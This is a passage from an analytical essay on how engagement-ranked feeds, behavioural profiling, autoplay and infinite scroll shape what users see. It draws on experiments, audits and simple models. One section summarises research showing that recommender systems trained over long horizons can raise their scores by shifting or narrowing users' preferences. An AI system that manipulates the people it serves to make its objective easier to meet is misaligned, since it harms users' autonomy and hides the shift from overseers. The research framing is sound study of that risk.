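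X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, conceded in a post quoted by 404 Media that the reply predictor had been "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait" and that the company knew angry replies caused people to see more of it. He said X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost, which had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The weights X published that August show only a fourfold boost, and Bier gave no data for the reduction. His post is still useful evidence that angry replies led X to show people more ragebait, and that a company can weaken this effect by changing what it counts when ranking posts.

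### A model with two selves

A platform that wanted only to please its users could still misread them in this way. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

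Their model splits the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead and whose judgement counts as the user's real benefit. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
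- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. The authors call this "moreishness".

The session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is getting something out of the feed. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough, but the user stays for as long as each item hooks the impulsive self. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W in lost time. So:

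expected items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second quantity is negative, the reflective self keeps the user away altogether. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Feed | q | p | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
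| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds produce sessions of the same length, but the user gains nine times as much from the second. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If it keeps raising *p* from the starting point, sessions grow to ten items, and the user's net benefit falls to zero. Beyond that the user quits "cold turkey", so the engineers see engagement rise steadily and then collapse. In the model, a more moreish feed may also be a better one, up to a point, because *p* and *v* can rise together.

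Other data could separate the cases. A platform can survey people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The platform can also ask people how long they meant to stay and subtract that from how long they stayed, which gives the length of the second phase. It can count users as well as minutes, because a change that lengthens sessions but drives some people away suggests a high *p*. Finally, it can suggest breaks during sessions. A break gives people who are merely hooked a chance to leave, while those who are still interested will carry on, so many departures straight after breaks would be a warning sign.

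The model does not show how many real sessions resemble the third row of the table. It also assumes that only the reflective self's wishes count, which someone who defends idle pleasure could reject. And it assumes that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth to them, but people who underestimate how long they will stay may never reach the point of quitting.

### The case that users get what they want

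Defenders of engagement ranking can say that people have limited time, so how they spend it is better evidence of their preferences than what they tell a researcher, which requires them to give up nothing. In this view, people asked about their ideal feed describe the person they would like to be, and a company that followed those answers instead of their choices would be paternalistic and its feed dull. Defenders can also argue that markets correct the worst mistakes, because advertisers avoid appearing beside abusive content and users who feel worse eventually leave. Zuckerberg used a version of this market argument in 2018, when he wrote that provocative content could degrade the quality of Facebook's services.

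Some of the evidence fits this view. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, participants spent 1.8 minutes more a day on other sites where nothing was hidden, mainly social media such as Reddit. Engagement fell most among people whose feeds had been more toxic to begin with, which is what we would expect if some of them liked such posts. About half the participants answered a final survey, which found no significant improvement in their well-being. The researchers warn that this part of the study had little statistical power, but the result does not support the idea that people were relieved.

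The charge that stated preferences are merely aspirational has had a more direct test. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, trained one model to predict which news articles a person would "actually" want to read and another to predict which they would "ideally" want to read. They then gave 6,488 new participants a single recommendation each, from one of the models or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed:

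| | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

All participants had to read the recommended article before giving their reactions, so the later ratings do not come only from people who chose it. People still valued the "ideal" article after reading it and were willing to pay more for the service that supplied it, so their aspirations were evidently sincere. But they enjoyed it less, and a defender of engagement ranking may fairly ask why enjoyment should count for less than a feeling of self-improvement. The "actual" preferences were ratings that people gave, not records of what they did. Reactions to one article in a survey are also weak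 evidence of how people respond over months of evenings on a phone, when they are tired. Both kinds of personalised recommendation did better than the random one on every measure, so a prediction of what people will read is a useful but incomplete guide to what they value.

The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished clearly between posts that tend to draw engagement and posts that an ideal feed should put first. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, but not the political ones, which suggests that the gap between what engages users and what they want depends on the subject.

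The argument that advertisers give platforms a reason to remove harmful material is weaker. Many advertisers raised concerns about Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and the average price of a thousand advertising views fell from $1.75 that year to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who report these figures, call the evidence anecdotal, and prices alone don't show how many advertisements the company sold. They also cite research showing that advertisers are often unaware of misinformation near their advertisements, and advertisers can't penalise a platform for misinformation they don't notice. The researchers estimate that hiding toxic posts would have had an immediate cost to Facebook and Twitter of about $440 over six weeks across all the participants, or about 60 cents per participant, unless advertisers paid more to appear in the cleaner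 feeds.

Retention is the most serious part of the defence, but the experiments test it least. People said they were more likely to use the "ideal" service again, which suggests that they may reward a feed that serves their better intentions, but doesn't show whether they would return. In the toxicity experiment, people visited Twitter and YouTube less often once the toxic posts had gone, whereas the retention argument predicts that they would visit more. Six weeks may be too short for resentment to build up, though. Platforms could settle the matter by withholding a change from some users (a holdout group) for a year or more and comparing how many people left with and without it. Even then, an average would show little about a minority who stay because they find it hard to stop.

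## How behavioural profiling builds a feed from small signals

One of China's largest short-video platforms shows a typical user about 400 videos a day. The user watches about 120 for at least five seconds and swipes past the rest. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, point out that the user has to consider every video, at least briefly, because each one starts playing on the full screen. All 400 therefore give the platform an implicit signal, even if the user never taps anything. The argument's third premise is that profiles use such signals to select more videos like the ones the user watched.

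### From a pause to a profile

A few hundred signals a day soon form a pattern, although each one is poor evidence on its own because people also linger on things they dislike. On the Chinese platform, a finished video replays until the user swipes, so someone who has put the phone down can produce a string of rewatches unless the engineers filter them out.

The platform stores that pattern as a vector, a list of numbers that engineers call an embedding. Each video has a vector too. In a common textbook version, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions on the two lists and adds up the results. A higher total means a better match. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses this method in its model.

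Real vectors contain many unlabelled numbers, but two are enough for an illustration. Suppose a breakup video has the vector (0.9, 0.1), a football clip has the vector (0.1, 0.9), and the user has mostly watched football. Each time she watches a breakup video to the end, the software moves her vector a fifth of the way towards that video's vector.

| | User's vector | Score of a breakup video | Score of a football clip |
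|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (0.20, 0.70) | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| After one breakup video | (0.34, 0.58) | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| After two | (0.45, 0.48) | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| After three | (0.54, 0.41) | 0.53 | 0.42 |

Three videos are enough to reverse the order. The Chinese platform sends videos to the phone in batches of 10 to 20, and a system that updates the vector between batches can change the feed within one sitting. Designers choose how far each update moves the vector. Large updates make the feed respond quickly to a new interest, but also to what someone watches during one bad evening.

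The software sets these vectors during training, adjusting them until they predict who watched what. Videos with the same audience end up with similar vectors, and so do people with the same habits, which lets the system make guesses about videos a user has never watched. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) models this type of system, called collaborative filtering, which suggests items that similar users have consumed. If people who watched the breakup video also tended to watch videos about insomnia, the girl who was watching football last week may be shown a video about insomnia next.

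A system built this way can respond to distress without representing it. People who are unhappy may watch some of the same things, and the training will then place them near one another, just as it does with people who restore old tractors. Nothing in the vector marks the unhappy group as needing care. The Chinese platform's score also accounts for the time of day, so the system could learn that a user lingers on certain videos at two in the morning without anything in the software representing loneliness.

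### A toy feedback loop

A small difference in behaviour can grow because what the feed shows a user affects the behaviour it uses to choose what to show next. The following example uses invented numbers and does not describe a real platform.

A feed begins with 5 per cent sad videos. The viewer finishes 60 per cent of the sad videos and 50 per cent of the others. In each round, the system gives each kind of video a share proportional to its last share multiplied by its completion rate:

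new sad share = (0.6 × old sad share) / (0.6 × old sad share + 0.5 × old share of other videos)

In the first round, the sad share rises from 5 per cent to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.475), or 5.9 per cent, a change that nobody would notice. But the odds (the sad share divided by the other share) grow by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 every round. They start at 5/95, or 0.053. After 10 rounds they are 0.33, a sad share of about 25 per cent, and after 20 rounds they are 2.02, a share of about 67 per cent.

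The platform can interrupt the loop by capping sad videos at, say, 20 per cent of the feed, or by filling part of the feed with videos drawn at random from a catalogue in which 5 per cent are sad.

| Feed | Sad share after 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 25% | 67% | close to 100% |
| Cap at 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% of the feed is random | 15% | 28% | 46% |
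| 20% of the feed is random | 11% | 13% | 15% |

Doubling the random part of the feed from 10 to 20 per cent does much more than double its effect, because it stops the share of sad videos from growing. While that share is small, the personalised part of the feed multiplies it by about 1.2 each round. If the personalised part makes up 90 per cent of the feed, the overall multiplier is about 1.08, so the share grows. At 80 per cent it is 0.96, and the share settles at a low level maintained by the random videos. A cap on sad videos is more dependable, but it requires software to recognise them, which the rest of the system does not need. Random exploration displaces some videos that the viewer would have liked better.

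This example assumes that the viewer finishes 60 per cent of sad videos in every round and that the videos never get sadder, so the loop produces repetition without escalation. A real viewer would probably get bored, which would slow or reverse the loop. Completion rates can also mislead. If sad videos happen to be shorter, people will finish more of them without preferring them.

### What 25 videos did to a TikTok feed

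*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, March 2026) measured how quickly a real feed follows an interest. "Personalisation drift" is the paper's term for a gradual change in the mix of videos a user is shown. The researchers ran 68 sock-puppet accounts through American proxy servers. Each account began with one day of searching for an assigned topic and watching 25 matching videos to the end, liking and bookmarking each one. After a day's wait, it scrolled the For You feed for about an hour a day, reacting to matching videos in the same way and skipping the rest after one or two seconds. The researchers used a language model to identify matching videos. The main runs lasted 15 days in September 2025, and a smaller one lasted nine days in January 2026. The accounts encountered more than 80,000 different videos.

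Thirty-two accounts searched for cooking and for one divisive topic: American politics, vaccines, climate change or the claim that the earth is flat. Videos on either subject soon made up about 70 per cent of their feeds. Nearly all of these videos were about cooking, even after the accounts had watched another 25 videos on the divisive topic.

Another 32 accounts searched only for the divisive topic, but watched cooking videos when these turned up. Each topic had eight accounts, and the number of videos on it that they met over the 15 days differed enormously:

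| Topic | Videos on the topic |
|---|---|
| American politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Political videos soon made up 60 to 80 per cent of the feed and mostly stayed at that level, except for two periods, late on the third and sixth days, when their share fell to about 20 per cent. Pecher and colleagues interpret these drops as exploration, when the system tries out other material. On the other three topics, cooking videos gradually took over the feed.

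The toy loop alone cannot explain this, because the accounts responded identically to a cooking video and a vaccine video that matched their views. A rule based only on their behaviour would have left the ratio between the two unchanged, so something else favoured cooking. TikTok may suppress topics that attract misinformation, or it may have more cooking videos that other people like. The researchers doubt that popularity explains everything, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and for American politics had similar numbers of uses. A feed that learns from behaviour can treat two equally strong interests very differently, which gives the platform considerable room to intervene.

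The political accounts mostly got videos from the side they had started on, with no drift towards either party. Four other accounts that watched both sides equally got mainly videos opposed to Donald Trump, and slightly more of them over time, though the researchers think news events may explain that. They recorded each video's topic and side but not how extreme it was, so the audit provides little evidence about escalation. It also doesn't show that pauses alone are enough to shape a feed, since every account also searched, liked and bookmarked. Likes and bookmarks on 25 videos are a strong signal from a new account, even though the number is small.

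### Advertisements that follow a minor's interests

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. It defines an advertisement as material that the platform itself is paid to promote. If a make-up company pays an influencer to praise a lipstick and TikTok gets none of the money, the video falls outside the ban.

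For *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues ran pairs of accounts in Germany for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025. Each pair shared an interest, but one account had a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The analysis covers six accounts, focused on beauty, fitness or gaming, which were shown 7,095 videos. A model classed 1,346 of these as advertising.

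TikTok seems to keep to the law. The three minors' accounts got 28 formal advertisements between them, against 515 for the three adults', and the minors' showed no consistent match with their interests. Creators' advertisements were another matter, and most of these carried no label. The researchers compared how often they matched an account's interest with how often the same subject appeared in creators' advertisements shown to accounts of the same age group with other interests. For the 16-year-old interested in beauty, 136 of 148 were about beauty, or 92 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the other minors. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

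| Interest | Minor's account | Adult's account |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 86 | 60 |
| Fitness | 84 | 67 |
| Gaming | 93 | 87 |

Solarova and colleagues stress that the minors' gaps are five to eight times as large as those for adults' formal advertisements, which were 10 to 16 points, but this compares two different forms of advertising. In the columns here, which both cover creators' advertisements, the minors' gaps are 6 to 26 points larger, and with one account in each cell even that difference could be chance. The model's labels for the type of advertisement matched those of human checkers only about 90 per cent of the time.

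The finding is still important because the result probably didn't require anyone to target children. The girl's account was used to watch beauty videos, many of which are advertisements, and the feed showed her more of the same. European data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's interests and behaviour. By that definition, an ordinary personalised feed is entirely profiling, and a ban that covers only ads bought from the platform doesn't apply to most of it.

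A fourth pair of accounts, interested in politics, had to be dropped because both were shown niche political content that the model could not label reliably. Much of it was AI-generated satire or Pakistani politics, although the accounts were in Germany. A feed can evidently narrow a broad interest in ways the user did not ask for.

### Whether a feed learns a taste or creates one

When a feed fills with one subject, the person may already have been interested in it or the feed may have created the interest, and the platform's records look much the same in both cases. The stored profile is also not proof of what a person likes, because it can change when their tastes have not. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) found in an offline simulation that repeated rounds of recommendation shifted the system's representation of its users' preferences.

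In the toy loop, the viewer's interests were fixed. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens when they change too. They distinguish two terms that people often use interchangeably. A filter bubble is the narrow selection that the system serves, while an echo chamber is when repeated exposure strengthens or weakens a person's interest. They call a person's interests degenerate if these can move without limit from where they began. The interests are weakly degenerate if the distance exceeds any given bound at some time, even if it later shrinks, and strongly degenerate if it eventually stays above any given bound.

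In the main simulation, a system chooses five items at a time from 100, for 5,000 steps. Clicking an item raises the user's interest in it by a small fixed amount, and ignoring it lowers that interest by the same amount. The study compared five recommenders. With every one except random selection, both the items served and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to about five. The more accurately the system knew the user, the faster this happened. Even random selection eventually moved people's interests to extremes, though much more slowly, because in this model exposure alone is enough to shift interests.

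One remedy, adding random noise to an accurate system, sped the process up when the amount was small, because the system happened to find items that reinforced themselves more strongly than those it had been serving. Only larger amounts slowed it down. The best protection was constant exploration combined with a supply of new items that kept pace with the number served, so that the system could limit how often it served any one item. TikTok's large supply of new videos may not provide this protection, because an "item" in the model may also be a whole category. If a feed already consists of videos about heartbreak, a thousand new ones don't add a new category.

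Jiang and colleagues assumed that exposure changes interest and worked out the consequences. They acknowledged that users' real interests are hidden and that studying actual users would require a good way to measure them. Two large field experiments come closer to measuring those interests, and both suggest that feeds mostly learn tastes people already have.

For a week in 2022, a Chinese platform tried to get people to go to bed by raising the ranking scores of short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should sleep. The boost applied to randomly chosen users between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped once a user had been shown one of the videos. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

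Their explanation is that the system had been showing some people too little celebrity entertainment to have evidence that they would watch it. The sleep reminders supplied that evidence, and the feed then gave more weight to related videos. By this account, the campaign revealed an interest these users already had, and it shows how one extra exposure may change a feed for weeks. But nobody measured the users' interests directly, so the reminders may also have created some of the interest that the system then detected.

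*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment in India that removed personalisation altogether. A TikTok-like platform with about 200 million users gave 2 million of them randomly chosen posts, while 6 million others kept the usual feed. Over a month, the average user with the random feed spent 35 per cent less time on the platform and saw 27 per cent fewer "toxic" posts, meaning posts that attack or threaten minorities, chiefly Muslims.

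The effect depended on what people had watched before. Among users who had seen the most toxic posts, those with the normal feed saw 38 in the month, and those with the random feed saw about half as many. Users who had seen the fewest saw about 13 with the random feed instead of 10, so personalisation had slightly reduced their exposure. Users with the random feed were 18 per cent more likely to share a toxic post they saw. In Kalra's model of these users, a 1 per cent cut in exposure reduces the sharing of toxic posts by only 0.16 per cent. A survey found no change in the political attitudes of users with the random feed.

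All this fits a system that follows existing tastes. However, the model assumes that tastes are fixed, so the 0.16 is not independent evidence that they are. The users had also been on the platform before the experiment began, so although their tastes persisted through a month without personalisation, the experiment does not show where those tastes came from.

### The incentive to make people easier to please

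A recommender could increase engagement by changing its users, even if no engineer intended it to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a system that is scored on how well it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by predicting more accurately or by making its users more predictable, either because their interests change or because the unpredictable ones leave. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change that a system causes in its own incoming data.

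A recommender has an incentive to change its users whenever doing so would improve its score, but whether it acts on that incentive depends on how it is trained. A system that learns only from the next click gains nothing from having changed someone last week, so its training does not expose it to the incentive. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site and trained 20 recommenders side by side, replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best at regular intervals. The scoring rule stayed the same, but selecting over longer periods exposed the recommenders to the incentive. They became accurate sooner than recommenders trained without these replacements, and their users' interests changed faster and further.

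The researchers built the simulated readers to grow more interested in whatever topic the site put first, so the experiment shows nothing about real readers. It does illustrate a risk in how companies choose software. A platform selects in a similar way when it tests many versions and keeps those with the best results over several months, and a version might win by changing its users' interests without anyone noticing.

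Carroll and colleagues call such changes induced preference shifts. They are most concerned about systems trained to maximise engagement over a long period, an approach that platforms increasingly use. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more material for them or because people with strong tastes of this kind engage more, so a system trained this way can increase engagement by moving users towards them. The usual measures would not reveal the shift, because engagement would look excellent even if a feed completely replaced what someone cared about, as long as the person kept watching.

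Researchers have proposed comparing the change in a person's preferences with a "safe" one, such as the change that random recommendations would have produced. Suppose a viewer values the videos in a personalised feed at 0.9 each after a month of using it, but would have valued them at 0.4 after a month of random videos. The difference of 0.5 is a warning sign, though not proof of harm, since people also acquire good tastes from good recommendations. In the researchers' simulation, long-term training pushed everyone's preferences towards one spot. A system that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree, so a short planning horizon does not guarantee safety.

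The theory also matters for remedies. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) shows in a model that adding a penalty for harm to the system's objective may not change the best policy if the calculation ignores how recommendations change what people want. But these findings all come from models, and Pappalardo and colleagues caution that simulations rest on heavy assumptions and may not match what happens on real platforms.

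*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) provides the closest evidence from a working platform. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American X users to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small effect. In this group, 11.7 per cent of those who switched followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who did not. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

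Switching the ranked feed off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to people continuing to follow accounts they had followed because of the feed. This asymmetry also weakens any argument from the Indian experiment that feeds don't change people, because that experiment only switched personalisation off.

So a deployed feed has changed some of its users' opinions and whom they follow. That is different from making them want harmful material, and the study does not suggest that X's system changed people because the change made them easier to satisfy. Nobody has yet shown that any deployed platform changes users for that reason. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". To measure it, a platform could give two groups of new users different feeds for some months, then offer both the same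 varied selection and see whether they choose differently.

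## What autoplay and infinite scroll add

The argument's fourth premise is that the interface keeps the session going, mainly through autoplay and infinite scroll. This matters because a user's profile has no effect once they put the phone down. With these features, the next item in the ranking appears without the user having to choose anything.

Autoplay differs slightly between services. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) explains that on Netflix, a button for the next episode appears as the closing credits approach, and the episode starts if the viewer does nothing for five seconds. With autoplay off, the button still appears, but the viewer has to press it to start the episode. YouTube works in much the same way. On TikTok, each video starts by itself once it reaches the screen, but the viewer has to swipe to get there, and the Netflix paper acknowledges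 that a swipe could count as a form of consent.

With infinite scroll, the feed has no last page. Infinite scroll and autoplay are both separate from ranking. A platform could add them to a chronological feed, or show a ranked list ten items at a time with a play button on each. It could also remove autoplay without reordering the videos, or change the ranking score and still have an endless feed.

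### Longer sessions, fewer choices and more data

Critics say that autoplay and infinite scroll lengthen sessions by removing "stopping cues", such as closing credits or the bottom of a page, which signal that it might be time to do something else. Without a cue, the user has to decide to stop unprompted. In the two-selves model of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, this would mean a higher *p*, the chance that the user continues to the next item without deciding to.

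Critics also say people choose less deliberately, which would matter even if sessions stayed the same length. Someone picking from a list sees a title and picture and can decline, whereas autoplay shows the opening seconds before the viewer knows what the video is. The Netflix paper cites complaints that autoplay has forced violent content on people, and an experiment in which TikTok's design reduced users' ability to think analytically and made them more susceptible to misinformation.

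Finally, an endless feed gives the platform more data. In the six months before the Netflix study began, its 76 participants each watched about two programmes a day. The typical user of the Chinese short-video platform that Luo, Yao and Zhang studied gets about 400 videos a day, and the timing of each swipe measures how long the user stayed on a video. A swipe also shows that somebody was there, whereas the log of an episode that starts by itself looks the same whether the viewer wanted it or had left the room.

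### Turning autoplay off on Netflix

The claim about longer sessions has some experimental support. In the summer of 2023, researchers recruited Americans who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. They randomly assigned 38 to switch it off and 38 to leave it on, for 10 to 17 days. A browser extension checked the setting, which applies to all of a user's devices. Participants then used their legal right to request their records from Netflix, so the researchers could compare their viewing during the study with that of the previous six months.

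| Measure | Average before the study | Effect of turning autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | about 50 minutes | −21.0 minutes |
| Length of a session | 55.9 minutes | −17.6 minutes |
| Gap between items in a session | about 1 minute | +24.4 seconds |
| Gap between sessions | about 18 hours | no clear change |

The first figure is the difference between two increases. Both groups watched more than usual, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix, but viewing rose by 21 minutes less in the group without autoplay. Sessions, however, became shorter than before in that group and hardly changed in the other.

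Some of the 21 minutes may come from episodes that nobody watched. Several participants said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep, and others had it on while crocheting or playing games. With autoplay on, episodes can keep playing after someone falls asleep, and the logs count this as viewing. The researchers consider the logs a reasonable proxy because they used them the same way throughout, but autoplay itself would inflate the measure.

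The statistical test is also weaker than it looks. It compares each group's average during the study with its averages in 164 earlier periods, but those periods overlap so much that they amount to only about 16 separate ones. The test does not allow for differences in how individuals react to being studied, which could matter with 38 people in each group. The researchers also removed some people who had failed to switch autoplay off when asked, so those who remained in that group may have been more conscientious than the rest.

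Before the study, 95 per cent of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Afterwards, about half of those who had switched autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, and about a third planned to leave it off. One of them had started counting episodes because each one meant reaching for the remote. The researchers argue that the longer gaps between episodes let people make decisions that better fitted their viewing goals. This is plausible for that participant, but the researchers did not measure anyone's goals, and people who wanted autoplay back may simply have found using the remote a nuisance.

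Even if the effect is real, Netflix is a weak stand-in for a short-video feed. Participants spent 86 per cent of their viewing time on series, where the next item is typically the next episode, so autoplay mostly continues a choice the viewer has already made. On TikTok, the ranking system picks the next video, which usually comes from a stranger. A pause of 24 seconds is also short compared with an episode, but users of the Chinese platform watch most videos for less than five seconds. And since TikTok's users already swipe between videos, making them press play as well would be a different change from the one in the experiment, and its effect could be larger or smaller.

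### Interrupting an endless feed

In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) studied short-video feeds directly. For seven days, an Android app monitored 104 people's scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. Once someone had scrolled for more than 15 minutes, the app interrupted them in one of three ways, chosen at random. It showed a pop-up encouraging a break, made the picture gradually harder to see, or made the phone vibrate more and more. The last two interruptions intensified over three and a half minutes.

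The researchers measured how long people took to stop, then asked how useful, satisfying and controlling the interruption had felt. The pop-up worked fastest, but its ratings dropped quickly among people who did not act on it immediately. Ratings of the fading picture held up better as it intensified. The kind of interruption made little difference to people with low impulsivity, while highly impulsive people responded best to the pop-up, perhaps because the gradual changes were too subtle for them. Where people were and what they were doing had little influence.

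Every participant got some kind of interruption, so the study does not show how much time infinite scroll adds or a pop-up saves. The results suggest that an explicit prompt matters most to people who find it hardest to stop by themselves, which fits the idea that some long sessions continue because nothing prompts the user to stop. An earlier experiment that Meinhardt and colleagues cite disabled features such as infinite scroll and found 21 per cent less distraction, which is not the same as less time spent.

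Some research links long scrolling sessions to low mood and finds that people often scroll to cope with negative emotions. If so, people who are already unhappy may do a disproportionate share of the extra viewing. The link does not show whether the scrolling or the low mood came first.

### Volume and composition

Longer sessions increase the volume of what a person sees, meaning the number of videos. They need not change its composition, meaning the share that is harmful. Suppose someone watches 200 videos a day, of which 3 per cent are harmful:

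| Change | Videos a day | Harmful share | Harmful videos a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 3% | 6 |
| A fifth fewer videos | 160 | 3% | 4.8 |
| Half the harmful share | 200 | 1.5% | 3 |
| Both | 160 | 1.5% | 2.4 |

A user who sees six harmful videos would have to watch half as much to see only three, if shorter sessions were the only change. An interface change that shortens sessions by less than half would therefore leave most of the exposure in place. It would also cut harmless videos, including ones the user enjoyed, by the same proportion.

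The table assumes that harmful videos are spread evenly through the day. If they come late in a session, stopping early helps more. Suppose 2 per cent of the first 160 videos are harmful, and 7 per cent of the last 40. The total is still six, but stopping after 160 videos reduces it to 3.2, close to the three that would result from halving the share of harmful videos.

The feedback loop between viewing and ranking gives some reason to expect this pattern. In the toy example of a feed that responds to sad videos, the sad share passes 49 per cent after 16 rounds and reaches 67 per cent after 20, so a viewer who leaves early misses the most concentrated part. But the system still has the viewer's profile the next day, so shorter sessions would slow the narrowing without preventing it.

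### Whether autoplay changes the mix

Autoplay could also directly change the mix of videos people watch, because it replaces the viewer's choice with the item that the system ranks first. A viewer who would have avoided a violent video after reading its title may see more violence, while one who habitually picks the angriest title in the sidebar may see fewer angry videos. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare what people watch with autoplay on and off.

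Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat (2023), in *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube*, studied a closely related question but did not make that comparison. In February and March 2022 they used bots to run 5,438 "autoplay walks". Each bot started with a video from one of 25 channels, then played whatever YouTube queued next until it had watched five videos. Some channels made children's videos, some belonged to mainstream media, and the rest spanned the political right, including the alt-right, a loose far-right movement.

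After each video, the researchers collected about 300 recommendations from the bot's home page and compared them with those YouTube gave to bots with no history. They counted a walk as having left the mainstream if its recommendations fell below a similarity threshold that 95 per cent of the no-history bots' recommendations met.

Almost every walk that began with a children's video left the mainstream at once. Among walks that began on The Golden One, an alt-right channel, about 45 per cent had left after two videos, a smaller share than among walks that began with a random video from a newcomer's home page. Le Merrer and colleagues suspect that YouTube avoids autoplaying extreme videos, which would bring these walks back to more ordinary material. If they are right, autoplay on YouTube in 2022 reduced at least some viewers' exposure to extreme content.

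However, their measure captures how unusual a set of recommendations is, which has little to do with how harmful it is. Nursery rhymes are far from the mainstream but harmless, and a walk that stays within the mainstream could still include a few vicious videos. The bots also accepted every suggestion, which few people would do.

In another part of the study, viewing history alone was enough to change recommendations substantially, without autoplay. The researchers' software picked 20 videos at random from a popular children's channel, and bots watched them in a row. The share of children's videos among the bots' home-page recommendations rose from about 6 per cent to about 58 per cent, and most of the change came within the first three videos.

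The researchers simulated 100 users who accept every suggestion, with 1,000 videos, 100 of which belong to a special category. The chance that a user's next video comes from the category equals the category's share of their last ten videos. Eventually every user watches either nothing but the category or none of it. Because the rule favours neither outcome, the category's average share should stay near its original 10 per cent, with about ten users watching nothing else and the other ninety watching none of it. If autoplay makes people accept more suggestions, it could concentrate harmful material on a few of them without raising the average, and an audit that reported only the average would miss this.

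The Netflix experiment had groups with autoplay on and off, and its researchers hoped to compare what the groups watched as well as how much. They looked at the service's ten most popular titles, but these made up too little of the viewing for a useful test. They also found that when participants started a new title, they had already seen a trailer or other promotion for it 60 per cent of the time. Netflix often plays promotions automatically, so autoplay may influence what people choose, but people may have noticed trailers for programmes they would have watched anyway.

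None of this shows that autoplay increases the share of what people see that is harmful. YouTube could test whether it does by switching autoplay off for a randomly chosen group and comparing what they watch with what users who still have autoplay watch, including the most heavily exposed users in each group.

### The European Commission's case against TikTok and Meta

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates and to take effective measures against them. On 6 February, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to do either. It argued that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system together put users' brains into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive behaviour. It said TikTok had disregarded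 warning signs such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission also said that TikTok's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and that its parental controls took time and skill to set up.

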